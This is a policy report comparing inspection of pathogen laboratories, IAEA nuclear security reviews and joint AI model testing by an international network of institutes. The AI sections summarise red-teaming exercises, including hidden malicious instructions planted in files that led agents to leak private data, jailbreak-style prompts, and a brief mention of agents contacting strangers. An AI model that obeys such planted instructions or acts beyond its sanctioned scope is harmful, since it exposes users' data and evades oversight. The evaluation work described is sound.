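The Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah supplied dead anthrax to other laboratories, which used it to develop defences against biological weapons. Staff irradiated the spores, checked a sample for survivors and issued a "death certificate" for the batch. They certified 86 batches between 2004 and 2015.

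On 22 May 2015 a private company told CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment. When staff used a new CDC method to retest the 33 batches from which Dugway still had material, 17 contained live anthrax, according to the US Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). GAO put the total at 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors, across all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Army concluded that the shipments had not threatened public health, and credited the safeguards in place over the years.

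The batches contained only low concentrations of live spores, which are hard to find. A laboratory can test only part of a batch if it wants to use the rest. If it tests 5 per cent of a batch in which ten live spores are randomly scattered, it has about a 60 per cent chance of missing them all (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The Army's investigators argued that the regulations required a certainty no practical test could provide. They also thought that some damaged spores might have recovered after their batch passed the test.

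Besides difficult science, the investigators found a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008, and evidence that staff had manipulated or carelessly completed documents used to certify batches. Managers had played down earlier accidents or blamed outsiders. The investigators named 12 people whom the Army should consider holding accountable, including two former commanders of the site, but concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible. That conclusion calls for some caution because the Army was judging one of its own laboratories.

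The investigators also explained why previous inspections had missed the problems. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back their work with dangerous germs while inspectors were there. Inspectors came only every two or three years, and they read procedures and looked at the condition of the building but did not review how staff produced the anthrax. Unannounced visits would have prevented laboratories from preparing or cutting back their work, but inspectors would still have needed to ask how the laboratory knew its spores were dead.

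The programme eventually used its strongest power, suspension. In August the Army team sampled surfaces at Dugway and found contamination outside the sealed equipment. CDC inspected the laboratory again, suspended its permission to hold anthrax on 28 August, and extended the suspension to all select agents three days later. An adviser could not have suspended the laboratory's permission, but the programme did so three months after the company's warning.

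### Inspectors who belong to the agencies they inspect

CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that the programme regulates. GAO objected in 2017 that the programme was therefore not independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, and had never formally assessed the resulting risks. The inspectors mostly worked in different divisions from the laboratories, and the agencies had agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. In March 2015 they agreed that CDC would also lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's laboratories, but APHIS still led at least three of these later that year. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

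The programme's enforcement record also looked uneven. Between 2003 and 2016 it suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory. That laboratory was presumably Dugway, in which case the programme had not suspended any laboratory belonging to CDC or the Agriculture Department in those 14 years. The count alone does not prove favouritism, because federal laboratories might have had fewer serious violations. GAO found stronger evidence: the programme referred other laboratories to investigators for failing to kill their samples properly, but did not refer two incidents in 2014 at laboratories in CDC's parent department.

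Officials defended the arrangement by saying that inspectors could ask CDC's scientists about unfamiliar techniques and that the programme could respond quickly to an emergency such as Dugway. APHIS also depended on CDC for some expertise. CDC inspectors took part even in inspections of CDC's own laboratories because they knew more about human diseases. A government that moved its AI inspectors out of the agencies that test models could also struggle to find expertise, since most of the people who understand the tests may work for those agencies.

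In December 2017 the programme adopted a joint procedure under which APHIS leads inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC leads inspections of APHIS's. The agencies check before and after each inspection that they have followed the procedure. GAO reported that an external review of the programme's independence, completed in March 2019, made eight recommendations. It also reported that an independent board would assess the risks regularly from then on. GAO has closed all 11 of its own recommendations as implemented.

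This fix is sensible but limited. As GAO describes it, the procedure covers only laboratories owned by CDC and APHIS, not those of other agencies in the same two departments. One of the three inspections that GAO criticised was at a laboratory of the Agricultural Research Service, a sister agency of APHIS, so the new procedure might well still allow it. Each inspecting agency also knows that the other will soon inspect its laboratories, a problem Europe's cybersecurity authorities share. Switzerland avoided this problem by permanently transferring the inspection of one laboratory to another jurisdiction.

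Both departments still ran the programme in 2026. In June, it published a review of how promptly it had reported on the previous year's inspections (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). By its own count, it had issued 164 final reports, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days, and had taken 19 business days on average. That seems to be an improvement on 2016, when about 27 per cent of CDC's reports were late and one took 224 business days. Prompt reports allow laboratories to correct faults sooner, but they do not guarantee that inspectors examined the right things.

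### Proposals for an independent agency

Several recent proposals would take oversight of pathogen laboratories away from CDC and APHIS. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, recommended an agency separate from any that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. The nonprofit NTI (2025), which works on nuclear and biological threats, also called for an independent body. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes giving such a body control of the Select Agent Program and authority over research at any classification level.

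In 1974 Congress separated nuclear regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also been promoting the industry. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that handle pathogens and owns none of them. It took on this work after a smallpox outbreak in 1978.

Dugway complicates the case for these proposals, however, because CDC had no stake in the Army laboratory and its inspectors still did not find the problem. A new agency would remove a conflict of interest and might treat federal laboratories more evenly, but to find problems like Dugway's, it would also need inspectors who examine how dangerous procedures work.

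Some of the experts and laboratory staff GAO consulted thought the programme's inspections focused on the wrong things. Because Congress had created the programme in response to terrorism, inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and checking records, down to whether "Rob" and "Robert" were the same person. The programme had received no reports of theft since reporting began in 2003, and counting vials would not detect someone who stole a little from one and grew more. APHIS officials admitted that it was easier to check a lock than to judge whether staff were working safely.

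Many laboratories are also outside the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* criticised it for covering only a small list of deadly pathogens. A government that wrote a similar list of dangerous AI tests would have to keep revising it, and the list would probably omit the most novel test.

### Invited reviews of nuclear sites

The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) sends foreign specialists to examine how a country protects nuclear and other radioactive material. It covers theft and sabotage, not accidents, so it is only partly comparable to the pathogen programme. But it shows how a government can open very sensitive sites to outsiders.

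A review begins when a government asks for one and agrees its scope with the IAEA. The government can choose among five modules, which cover national rules, nuclear facilities, transport, other radioactive material, and computer and information security. Switzerland's follow-up review was the first to include all five, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The IAEA then assembles the team. A British nuclear security inspector led the eight-member team that visited Bangladesh in December 2025. The other members came from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia, the United States and the IAEA's staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia's state nuclear company is building the plant they visited, so the Russian member had a conflict of interest. The mix of nationalities gave some protection, because the British leader and the American member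 had little reason to go easy on Russian work.

A mission usually lasts about two weeks. The team reads laws and procedures, talks to officials and visits sites. The host controls which sites and documents the team sees, and the team must keep what it learns confidential. In early 2024, nine experts on a mission to the United States visited a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories, according to IAEA (2024). Sandia helps design American nuclear weapons. The visit shows that even a weapons laboratory can admit foreign reviewers if its government chooses which building they see.

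The team compares what it finds with international standards. According to the American policy organisation Stanley Center (2019), the main ones are the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material and the IAEA's guidance on how to meet it. The agency issued the fifth revision of its core recommendations in 2011, and an amendment that strengthened the treaty took effect in 2016. Shared standards make it harder for a host to dismiss a criticism as a foreigner's preference.

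At the end, the team gives the government a confidential report with recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice. The government does not have to act on it. It may invite a follow-up mission a few years later to see what has changed, but many governments have not. The IAEA counted 96 missions in the service's first 25 years, 22 of them follow-ups, although some countries had probably not had time to arrange one.

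The service carried out its 100th mission in Zambia. By then its teams had visited 60 countries and the IAEA's own laboratories near Vienna, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*. It has sent more teams since, including the one to Bangladesh.

A host may also publish its report. Australia did so after a follow-up mission in 2017, with some passages blacked out for security. *2017 IAEA IPPAS follow up mission to Australia*, a page from the country's foreign ministry (DFAT), lists four recommendations, 15 suggestions and five good practices from the seven experts. They judged Australia's system mature and said the country had used a 2013 review to improve it further. Countries with favourable reports have more reason to publish them, so published reports are probably more favourable than reports overall.

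### Compulsion and invitation compared

The usual argument for invited review is that people speak more openly to a colleague who cannot punish them. This is plausible, because a laboratory manager who admits a mistake to a Select Agent inspector may lose the registration that everyone's job depends on, whereas an IPPAS host risks little more than criticism in a private report. But Dugway's managers also played down accidents when they reported to their own headquarters, so removing the inspector would not necessarily have made them candid. An invited team also sees only what the host is willing to show.

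Mandatory inspections are most valuable when a site does not want to be examined. Dugway could not refuse the visit that led to its suspension. If reviews happen only by invitation, the governments that most need one may never ask, and nobody can order a government to fix the problems a review team finds. A state AI evaluator under pressure to finish a test before a model's release would also have a reason to put off inviting reviewers.

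IPPAS has no real equivalent to surprise visits, because the host spends months arranging each visit. The Select Agent Program decided in February 2017 to make all its routine visits between renewals unannounced. That should make it harder for laboratories to tidy up or stop dangerous work for the day. But key staff may be away and the most revealing procedure may not be running, so an inspector might learn more by asking to watch a particular experiment on an agreed date. A mixture of unannounced and scheduled visits seems better than either alone.

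The two systems are more alike in their secrecy than they first appear. The Select Agent Program publishes totals, but does not tell the public where its laboratories are, which germs they hold or how a particular laboratory broke the rules. Outsiders know so much about the laboratories in Atlanta and Dugway because CDC, the Army, Congress and GAO released separate reports after serious accidents. Australia has told the public more about its IPPAS mission than the Select Agent Program routinely discloses about any laboratory it inspects.

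Some information can circulate among laboratories without reaching the public. Since 2018 the programme has planned to share common violations, equipment failures and good practices from its inspections. The IAEA has published 100 good practices from its first 100 missions. These collections help other sites learn, but no one can use them to judge whether a particular site is safe.

### Whether either reduces accidents

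There is little direct evidence that inspections prevent accidents at pathogen laboratories. In 2019 the Federal Select Agent Program received 219 reports of possible releases, 13 of losses and none of thefts, according to an official report quoted by the campaign group Judicial Watch in *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at U.S. Labs*. In 2024, by its own count, the programme carried out 196 inspections and received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Release reports had therefore risen by about a quarter, which could mean more accidents, more work or more honest reporting. Frieden told Congress after the 2014 exposure that a rise in reports could be a sign of a better safety culture, but the totals alone are not enough to tell whether that explains this increase.

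None of the releases in either year made anyone ill, but illness is too rare to measure the effect of inspections. With no cases in 492 reports, the true chance of illness could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent per report (0.994⁴⁹² ≈ 0.05), even if all the reports were comparable. There is also no good comparison group of uninspected laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers safety at laboratories outside the programme, so their records are likely to be patchier.

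The programme was slow to study its own results. An internal CDC review in 2015 recommended looking for links between inspection findings and risk, but two years later officials told GAO that they did not yet have the tools to do so. By September 2020 they were scheduling inspections using scores based on a laboratory's size, the agents it held and its past violations. Inspectors may now visit more dangerous laboratories as a result, but nobody has shown that accidents fall afterwards. The switch to unannounced visits offers a better opportunity for study, because the programme could compare what inspectors found at the same laboratories before and after 2017. This would at least show whether unannounced visits uncover more faults.

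The evidence for IPPAS is even weaker. Thefts of nuclear material and attacks on plants are so rare that no one could detect a change in their number after a hundred missions. The most useful measure would be how many recommendations governments carried out, but outsiders cannot count these while most reports are confidential. The Australian follow-up is encouraging, though Australia volunteered for both visits and may have wanted to improve anyway. The Stanley Center claimed only that more missions may strengthen confidence in a country's security. The IAEA could let outsiders test stronger claims by publishing, without naming countries, the most common weaknesses its teams found and how many remained at follow-up.

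## Joint testing by the international network of AI institutes

Members of the Network have tested models together three times, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They published enough for outsiders to see where their results differed and often why, although state AI evaluators have no inspections like those the Select Agent Program carries out at pathogen laboratories, and no visits from foreign teams like the IPPAS missions to nuclear sites. The models are long out of date, so the scores matter mainly as history, but the findings on how test settings change a result are more useful.

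### The November 2024 pilot

The US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in the weeks before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes used two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and their experts met weekly. They chose public tests that were probably too easy to distinguish good models, because they wanted to learn about the process.

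Two of the three tests allow a comparison. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, including questions with no answer in the text. The SQuAD2.0 F1 score combines how much of the right answer the model gives with how little else it adds. Only the US institute ran the third test, which covered 14 languages.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
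| GSM8K (% correct) | 96.2, at first 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. The institutes then shared code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software picked the final answer out of the text. After the correction, Singapore's result was within 0.2 points of the US result. Singapore's first result had put the model's error rate at nearly three times the corrected rate.

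The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The US institute spent extra time on detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, while AISI gave basic instructions and no examples. The US score was 9.4 points higher.

The published margins are far smaller than that gap. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 96.4 per cent has a standard error of about half a point (√(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 1319) ≈ 0.005), which is the margin the US institute gave. The margins therefore seem to allow only for the limited number of questions. If the SQuAD2.0 margins are also standard errors, the UK and US results give an E_n of 9.4 (9.4 ÷ (2 × √(0.4² + 0.3²))). Metrologists start to worry when E_n is above 1.

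On SQuAD2.0, one institute had measured what the model did with a plain request and the other what it could do with help, so neither had made a mistake. But a minister who received "73.3 ± 0.4" from one and "82.7 ± 0.3" from the other could not have guessed this from the figures. The institutes discussed reporting the spread of scores across several ways of prompting, which is a sensible remedy.

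The pilot is the closest the Network has come to an inter-laboratory comparison, but it was not a proficiency test. Nobody set a reference value or a pass mark in advance, and Singapore corrected its result after seeing the others. That correction was right for joint research, but a proficiency test would have kept the original 89.9. The weakness of correcting results this way is that an institute whose result differs from the others will look harder for faults than institutes whose results agree.

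### Ten languages in February 2025

For the next exercise, Singapore and Japan led a study of whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The Network tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with requests about crime, private data and copyright, and with attempts to make the models ignore their instructions. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and then people fluent in each language graded them again.

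The human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The human and model graders disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent). In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful material, and the model grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

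Japan's institute published the counts for one set of prompts, and they show a larger problem than a disagreement rate suggests. Its staff judged 111 of 800 answers unacceptable. The model grader passed 59 of those 111 and never failed an answer that the staff had accepted. Relying on the grader would have put the share of unacceptable answers at 6.5 per cent, compared with the staff's 13.9 per cent.

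The human judgements were also imperfect as a reference value. Japan's institute noted that annotators could see which model had written an answer and what the model grader had decided. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. In one case, the models gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright controls, but the English annotator thought the answer was too vague to be useful, while the French annotator thought it could be acted on.

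The right answer sometimes depended on the country. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright safeguards under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. This was a good way to find out how much a result depends on who runs the test, but the Network did not compare the repeat results with Singapore's in its main findings.

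AISI also led a cybersecurity strand of the exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that AISI ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in two languages with ten attempts at each. AISI also gave the model 13,000 prompts from a French test, ten times each. Other members then studied the transcripts. Only AISI ran the model, so results could not be compared across institutes.

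Members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used AISI's Inspect software, which they found saved a lot of time. However, a fault in a shared platform can affect every member's results. Singapore's error was discovered in November because three institutes had run the same test separately.

### Fraud and private data in July 2025

The Network published its third exercise, on AI agents, for a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* called it the largest so far. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, was not among them.

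*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a strand led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of private information, in which two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, so a successful fraud harmed nobody. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a false identity. In others an innocent user asked the agent to read a file or website that contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

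The larger agent, Model A, passed an average of 46 per cent of tasks across the languages, and the smaller Model B passed 23 per cent. These averages are hard to interpret because a pass meant different things in different tasks. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, but failed if it refused an innocent one or broke down halfway through carrying it out. France's institute advised reading the results for each type of task separately.

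Canada's institute found that Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. The institute expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

Two other models graded the agents and disagreed with the human graders on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average. They were usually too lenient, but Japan's institute found large errors in both directions. On innocent English requests, human graders passed Model A on 68 per cent of tasks and Model B on 28 per cent. A model grader passed them on 68 and 72 per cent, which put Model B slightly ahead. On English tasks with hidden instructions to leak private data, human graders passed Model A on 84 per cent of tasks, but the same model grader passed it on only 28 per cent. An average over all the tasks would have hidden much of this,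 because the errors partly cancel out.

The human graders also disagreed with one another. Australia's institute put Model B's pass rate on the innocent English requests at 12 per cent and Japan's put it at 28, a difference of four tasks out of 25. Japan warned that its model labels might not match those in the main report, but most of its other English figures are very close to Australia's, so both were probably describing the same agent. Canada, South Korea and France also reported different overall English pass rates for Model A, at 57.1, 59.5 and 60 per cent respectively. The teams may have treated unclassifiable cases differently.

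These differences are small, but they come from teams describing the same set of English tests, so human grading needs its own margin of error. The number of tasks adds more uncertainty. With 156 tasks and one run of each, a pass rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about four percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

### How settings changed the cyber results

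The cybersecurity strand produced the Network's best evidence on test settings. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 challenges. They started from a common baseline and changed one setting at a time. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. A token is a word or part of a word, and the token budget limits how many an agent can use on a task.

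| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent; Model F's changed little |
| Attempts per task | Up to ten | Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Token budget | From 10,000 to 5 million | Little benefit beyond 1 million |
| Prompt | Two versions with extra guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
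| Tools | Removing Python or the command line | Slightly lower success, with far more tokens used |

The models may have responded differently to temperature because of two other settings. The institutes had configured Model F to ignore unlikely words, which limits how random its output can become, but had set no such limits on Model E. Two evaluators could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still run different tests.

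The agents were inconsistent on Intercode, so a single attempt at each challenge would have been a poor guide to whether they could solve it. Model F solved 45 of the 79 challenges in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39.

The finding on token budgets is less general than it looks. Doubling Model E's budget hardly helped, even though it had used up its original budget in 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, because it mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. But neither model solved more than about a tenth of Cybench, and AISI later reported that bigger budgets did produce higher success rates in cyber tasks. Seah and colleagues sensibly recommended trying several budgets on a comparable model before the main test.

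Removing a tool made less difference than one might expect, because the agents worked around this, for example by running Python through the command line. On Intercode, however, removing the Python tool multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120, and almost none of this effect was visible in success rates alone.

Some failures were unrelated to the models' ability. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one challenge, the prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues concluded that evaluators should check that every task can be solved.

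AISI led this strand and helped write the right advice, but it apparently did not follow that advice consistently, and faulty prompts contributed to its own incident a year later. This is a good reason to have someone else check its work.

The report also contains an error that a careful outside reader could have caught. The detailed analysis repeatedly identifies Model E as the one that did worse at higher temperatures, but the key findings name Model F, and AISI repeated the mistake in its online summary. It looks like a mix-up of labels, but it remained in a report with 70 named contributors. It also matters which model is named, because the report advises readers to tune temperature separately for each model.

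### Why none of these was a proficiency test

The three exercises look quite different when judged as inter-laboratory comparisons.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did several institutes test the same thing? | Yes, on two tests | Only in Japanese and Mandarin | They used the same cyber tasks but divided up the settings |
| Were the methods fixed? | Only partly | Mostly | A common baseline, then planned changes |
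| Was there a reference value? | No | Human grades, not blind | Known flags in cyber tasks; human grades elsewhere |
| Did they state uncertainty? | UK and US only | Not for the headline rates | For cyber results, but not for the main fraud and privacy rates |
| Did anyone score the institutes? | No | No | No |

A known flag is a reference value for checking whether an agent solved one challenge, but it does not give the true success rate that a competent institute should find for the model. The July 2025 exercise could have compared the institutes more directly if AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia had each run the whole baseline and published their results separately. Seah and colleagues pooled the results instead, so readers cannot tell whether the three institutes would have agreed.

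All three exercises were collaborative research, and the Network never claimed otherwise. They worked well as research, and the pilot exposed a real error within weeks. But taking part in them is not evidence that an institute measures accurately, and no government should present it that way. Nearly all the tests were public and most of the models were open, so secrecy was not the main obstacle to scoring the institutes.

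### The new name and the 2026 principles

In early December 2025 members met in San Diego and replaced "safety institutes" in the Network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described this as a change of mandate as well as name. The UK became the Network's coordinator.

The new mandate is closer to that of the national measurement institutes, but not all members describe their role in purely scientific terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will advocate for US interests. These aims need not affect a measurement, but a peer reviewer told to pursue them might find it awkward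 to report that a rival country's institute had done better work.

The Network published eight areas of consensus in February 2026. Besides the principles on uncertainty, quality checks and repeatable methods, members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, including whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. The SQuAD2.0 gap came from an unstated difference on this point. The members also agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow, and consider other languages and cultures.

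According to the AI Security Institute, members left five questions open: what to share, whether every evaluation needs a theory of how harm would occur, what to prioritise when money and time are short, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. NIST called the agreement "preliminary". The principles are so broad that an assessor would struggle to fail any testing body against them.

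### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guide to running automated benchmark tests on language models. CAISI had released the draft for public comment early that year, and the Network was still citing the draft version in July.

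Much of the advice closely matches the lessons of the joint exercises. Evaluators should run several trials of each question and compare a sample of a model grader's marks with human ones. They should keep full transcripts and record the model version, the company serving it and every setting. They should also investigate any score that differs substantially from the developer's.

The Network's most specific advice is about elicitation. It suggests dividing a test into three parts: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80 per cent for refining prompts, and 20–30 per cent for the final score. On a small test, this makes the final score imprecise. Only about ten of Cybench's 40 challenges would be left for it, and the score of a model that solves half of such challenges would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that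 the number of questions matters more.

Two institutes could follow all of this guidance and still disagree as widely as AISI and the US institute did on SQuAD2.0. The Network wants every model graded the same way, but it lets evaluators adapt prompts to each model when seeking its best performance. Following the guidance would show that an institute works in an orderly way and documents its choices but, as with accreditation, not that its results are right.

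The guidance also omits much of what state evaluators do. It covers automated tests that somebody else has already built, and it excludes:

- tests of agents;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task;
- assessments that need specialist expertise;
- measurements of how a model tends to behave;
- the interpretation of results.

For agents, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other sources, but says many of its own practices still apply. One of these is to disable internet access where it is not essential, to stop models cheating. AISI announced the guidance on 23 July, two days before its agents began contacting strangers over an open connection that AISI thought they needed.

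The Network wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, particularly new ones, and it does not commit members to follow it themselves or to let anyone check whether they do. An auditor could still use parts of it as a checklist, because they could easily check whether an institute kept its transcripts or tuned its prompts on separate questions. But the Network phrases its advice as what evaluators "should" do and has not decided which parts an institute with little money may skip. National measurement institutes, by contrast, accept regular reviews of their quality systems by their regional organisations.

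UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members have since tried to answer three of the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while withholding weapons-related and cyber test questions and details of how to defeat safeguards. France's institute recommended starting with light tests and asking what result would change a decision. Singapore's institute dealt with testing whole systems. The Canadian proposal would help an outside reviewer most, because it would make methods public even where the test questions had to stay secret.

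The Network plans to work next on guidance for agents. There is no public sign of a fourth joint exercise. AISI did not mention one in its account of the Seoul meeting. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study published in November 2026, cites the exercises of February and July 2025 but no later ones, though this is weaker evidence. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but no other members took part. The Network's own evidence on how agent results vary between settings therefore comes from models more than a year old, and it has not yet published a comparison of how much results vary between institutes.

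## Singapore's accreditation of AI testing firms and similar plans elsewhere

The Network's members have not yet scored one another's work, but one member, Singapore, has started accrediting private firms that test AI. It announced the first five in October 2026. Britain considered a similar scheme a year earlier and decided to wait, and American proposals would regulate auditors in other ways. All these plans cover companies, and apparently none requires a state AI evaluator to pass the same test.

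### What a firm must show

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the programme. According to Singapore's economic development agency (EDB, 2026), the foundation wanted to help businesses that struggled to find capable testers because there was no clear definition of a qualified tester.

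The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria. Applicants must be companies that sell technical testing services for generative AI applications, such as customer service chatbots. Companies that sell only testing software do not qualify. Applicants state which testing services they offer, and assessors check those claims against published guidelines, such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Applicants also need a relevant track record, a commitment to do business in Singapore, sustainable finances and enough capacity to do the work.

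The foundation says that accreditation covers a documented scope of tests and risks, and does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. The firm's findings apply to the system as it was when it was tested, so they do not cover later updates or problems that arise when a customer connects the system to other software. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that accredited firms have specific competencies and cannot necessarily test every type of AI.

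*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reported on 14 October that the first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were among six firms that the foundation had named as interested in May. The sixth, Asenion, may not have applied, or its application may still be open.

The AI Verify Foundation already knew most of these firms' work. It runs a "sandbox" that pairs testers with organisations that use AI. Its *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* lists the latest 13 projects, and four of the five accredited firms did nine of them between them. They tested, among other things, a legal research tool, an accounting application and a voicebot for training medical students. That experience should have helped the foundation judge the firms' competence, but it also means that the foundation had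 been promoting some applicants before it assessed them.

### How it differs from laboratory accreditation

The foundation's programme page does not mention ISO/IEC 17025 or who carries out the assessments. Singapore already has a national accreditor, the Singapore Accreditation Council, whose procedures for ordinary laboratories are a useful comparison.

| | Singapore Accreditation Council | AI Tester Accreditation Programme |
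|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | ISO/IEC 17025 | The foundation's criteria and published testing guidelines |
| Assessors | Specialists from government, universities and other laboratories | Not named on the programme page |
| Length | Four years, normally with a yearly inspection | 12 months, then a renewal application |
| Cost to the applicant | Annual fee and assessment charges | No application or accreditation fee |
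| Checks on the business itself | Mainly those that affect the quality of results | Also finances, track record and business activity in Singapore |

The new programme is therefore closer to a government list of vetted suppliers than to laboratory accreditation. Its published criteria do not require firms to pass a proficiency test or evaluate measurement uncertainty. A firm's financial health matters to customers who need the work finished, but it does not show that the firm can find serious faults in a chatbot.

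The 12-month limit and the absence of fees are better suited to AI than the Council's usual arrangements. Firms must prove themselves again before their methods are badly out of date, and the foundation can change its criteria at each renewal. Charging nothing removes its financial reason to keep applicants happy. But the foundation has another reason to be lenient. It wants to build up a supply of testing firms and offers accredited ones introductions to customers, so the programme would look like a failure if very few applicants succeeded.

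The foundation could deal with much of this by giving every applicant the same chatbot with faults planted in it and publishing how many each firm found. Nobody would have to reveal a dangerous test or an unreleased model. It would be a real proficiency test because the foundation would already know what the faults were.

### The proposed testing standard

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to use valid methods but does not supply any for AI. Singapore hopes to fill part of that gap with ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmarking and red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) called it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI and said it would make results easier to reproduce and compare. The international committee on AI standards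 was due to discuss it in Singapore that April.

ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* has a more modest formal status than the announcement suggests. In June, ISO listed it as a technical specification, a type of document that ISO often uses when a subject is still developing. The project was at stage 20.00, which means the committee had registered it as new work. A working group had prepared a draft, but later drafts, voting and publication were still to come. According to DIN, the German standards body, the project began on 12 September 2025 under a joint group of AI and software engineering specialists.

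The specification is to contain requirements as well as guidance, which would give assessors something more definite to check than the Network's 2026 principles. But it covers only systems that take a text prompt and return text. It would suit most of the chatbots in Singapore's sandbox and some of AISI's question-and-answer tests, but would be a poor fit for tests of agents, such as AISI's cyber evaluation in July.

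### Why Britain decided to wait

In September 2025 the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared three ways to improve the quality of private AI testing and auditing: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. Ministers preferred to start with the professionals, through a consortium that would develop the profession and a skills framework.

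The department said it would be "premature" to set up a regulated professional body and standard immediately. It objected to accreditation for a similar reason, saying the market was "not yet mature enough" to gain the full benefit. More than 524 companies offered such services in Britain, and their work varied so much that common requirements would be hard to write. Few technical standards existed for an accreditor to use. Certifying processes also created a risk that an official mark would imply agreement on methods where there was none.

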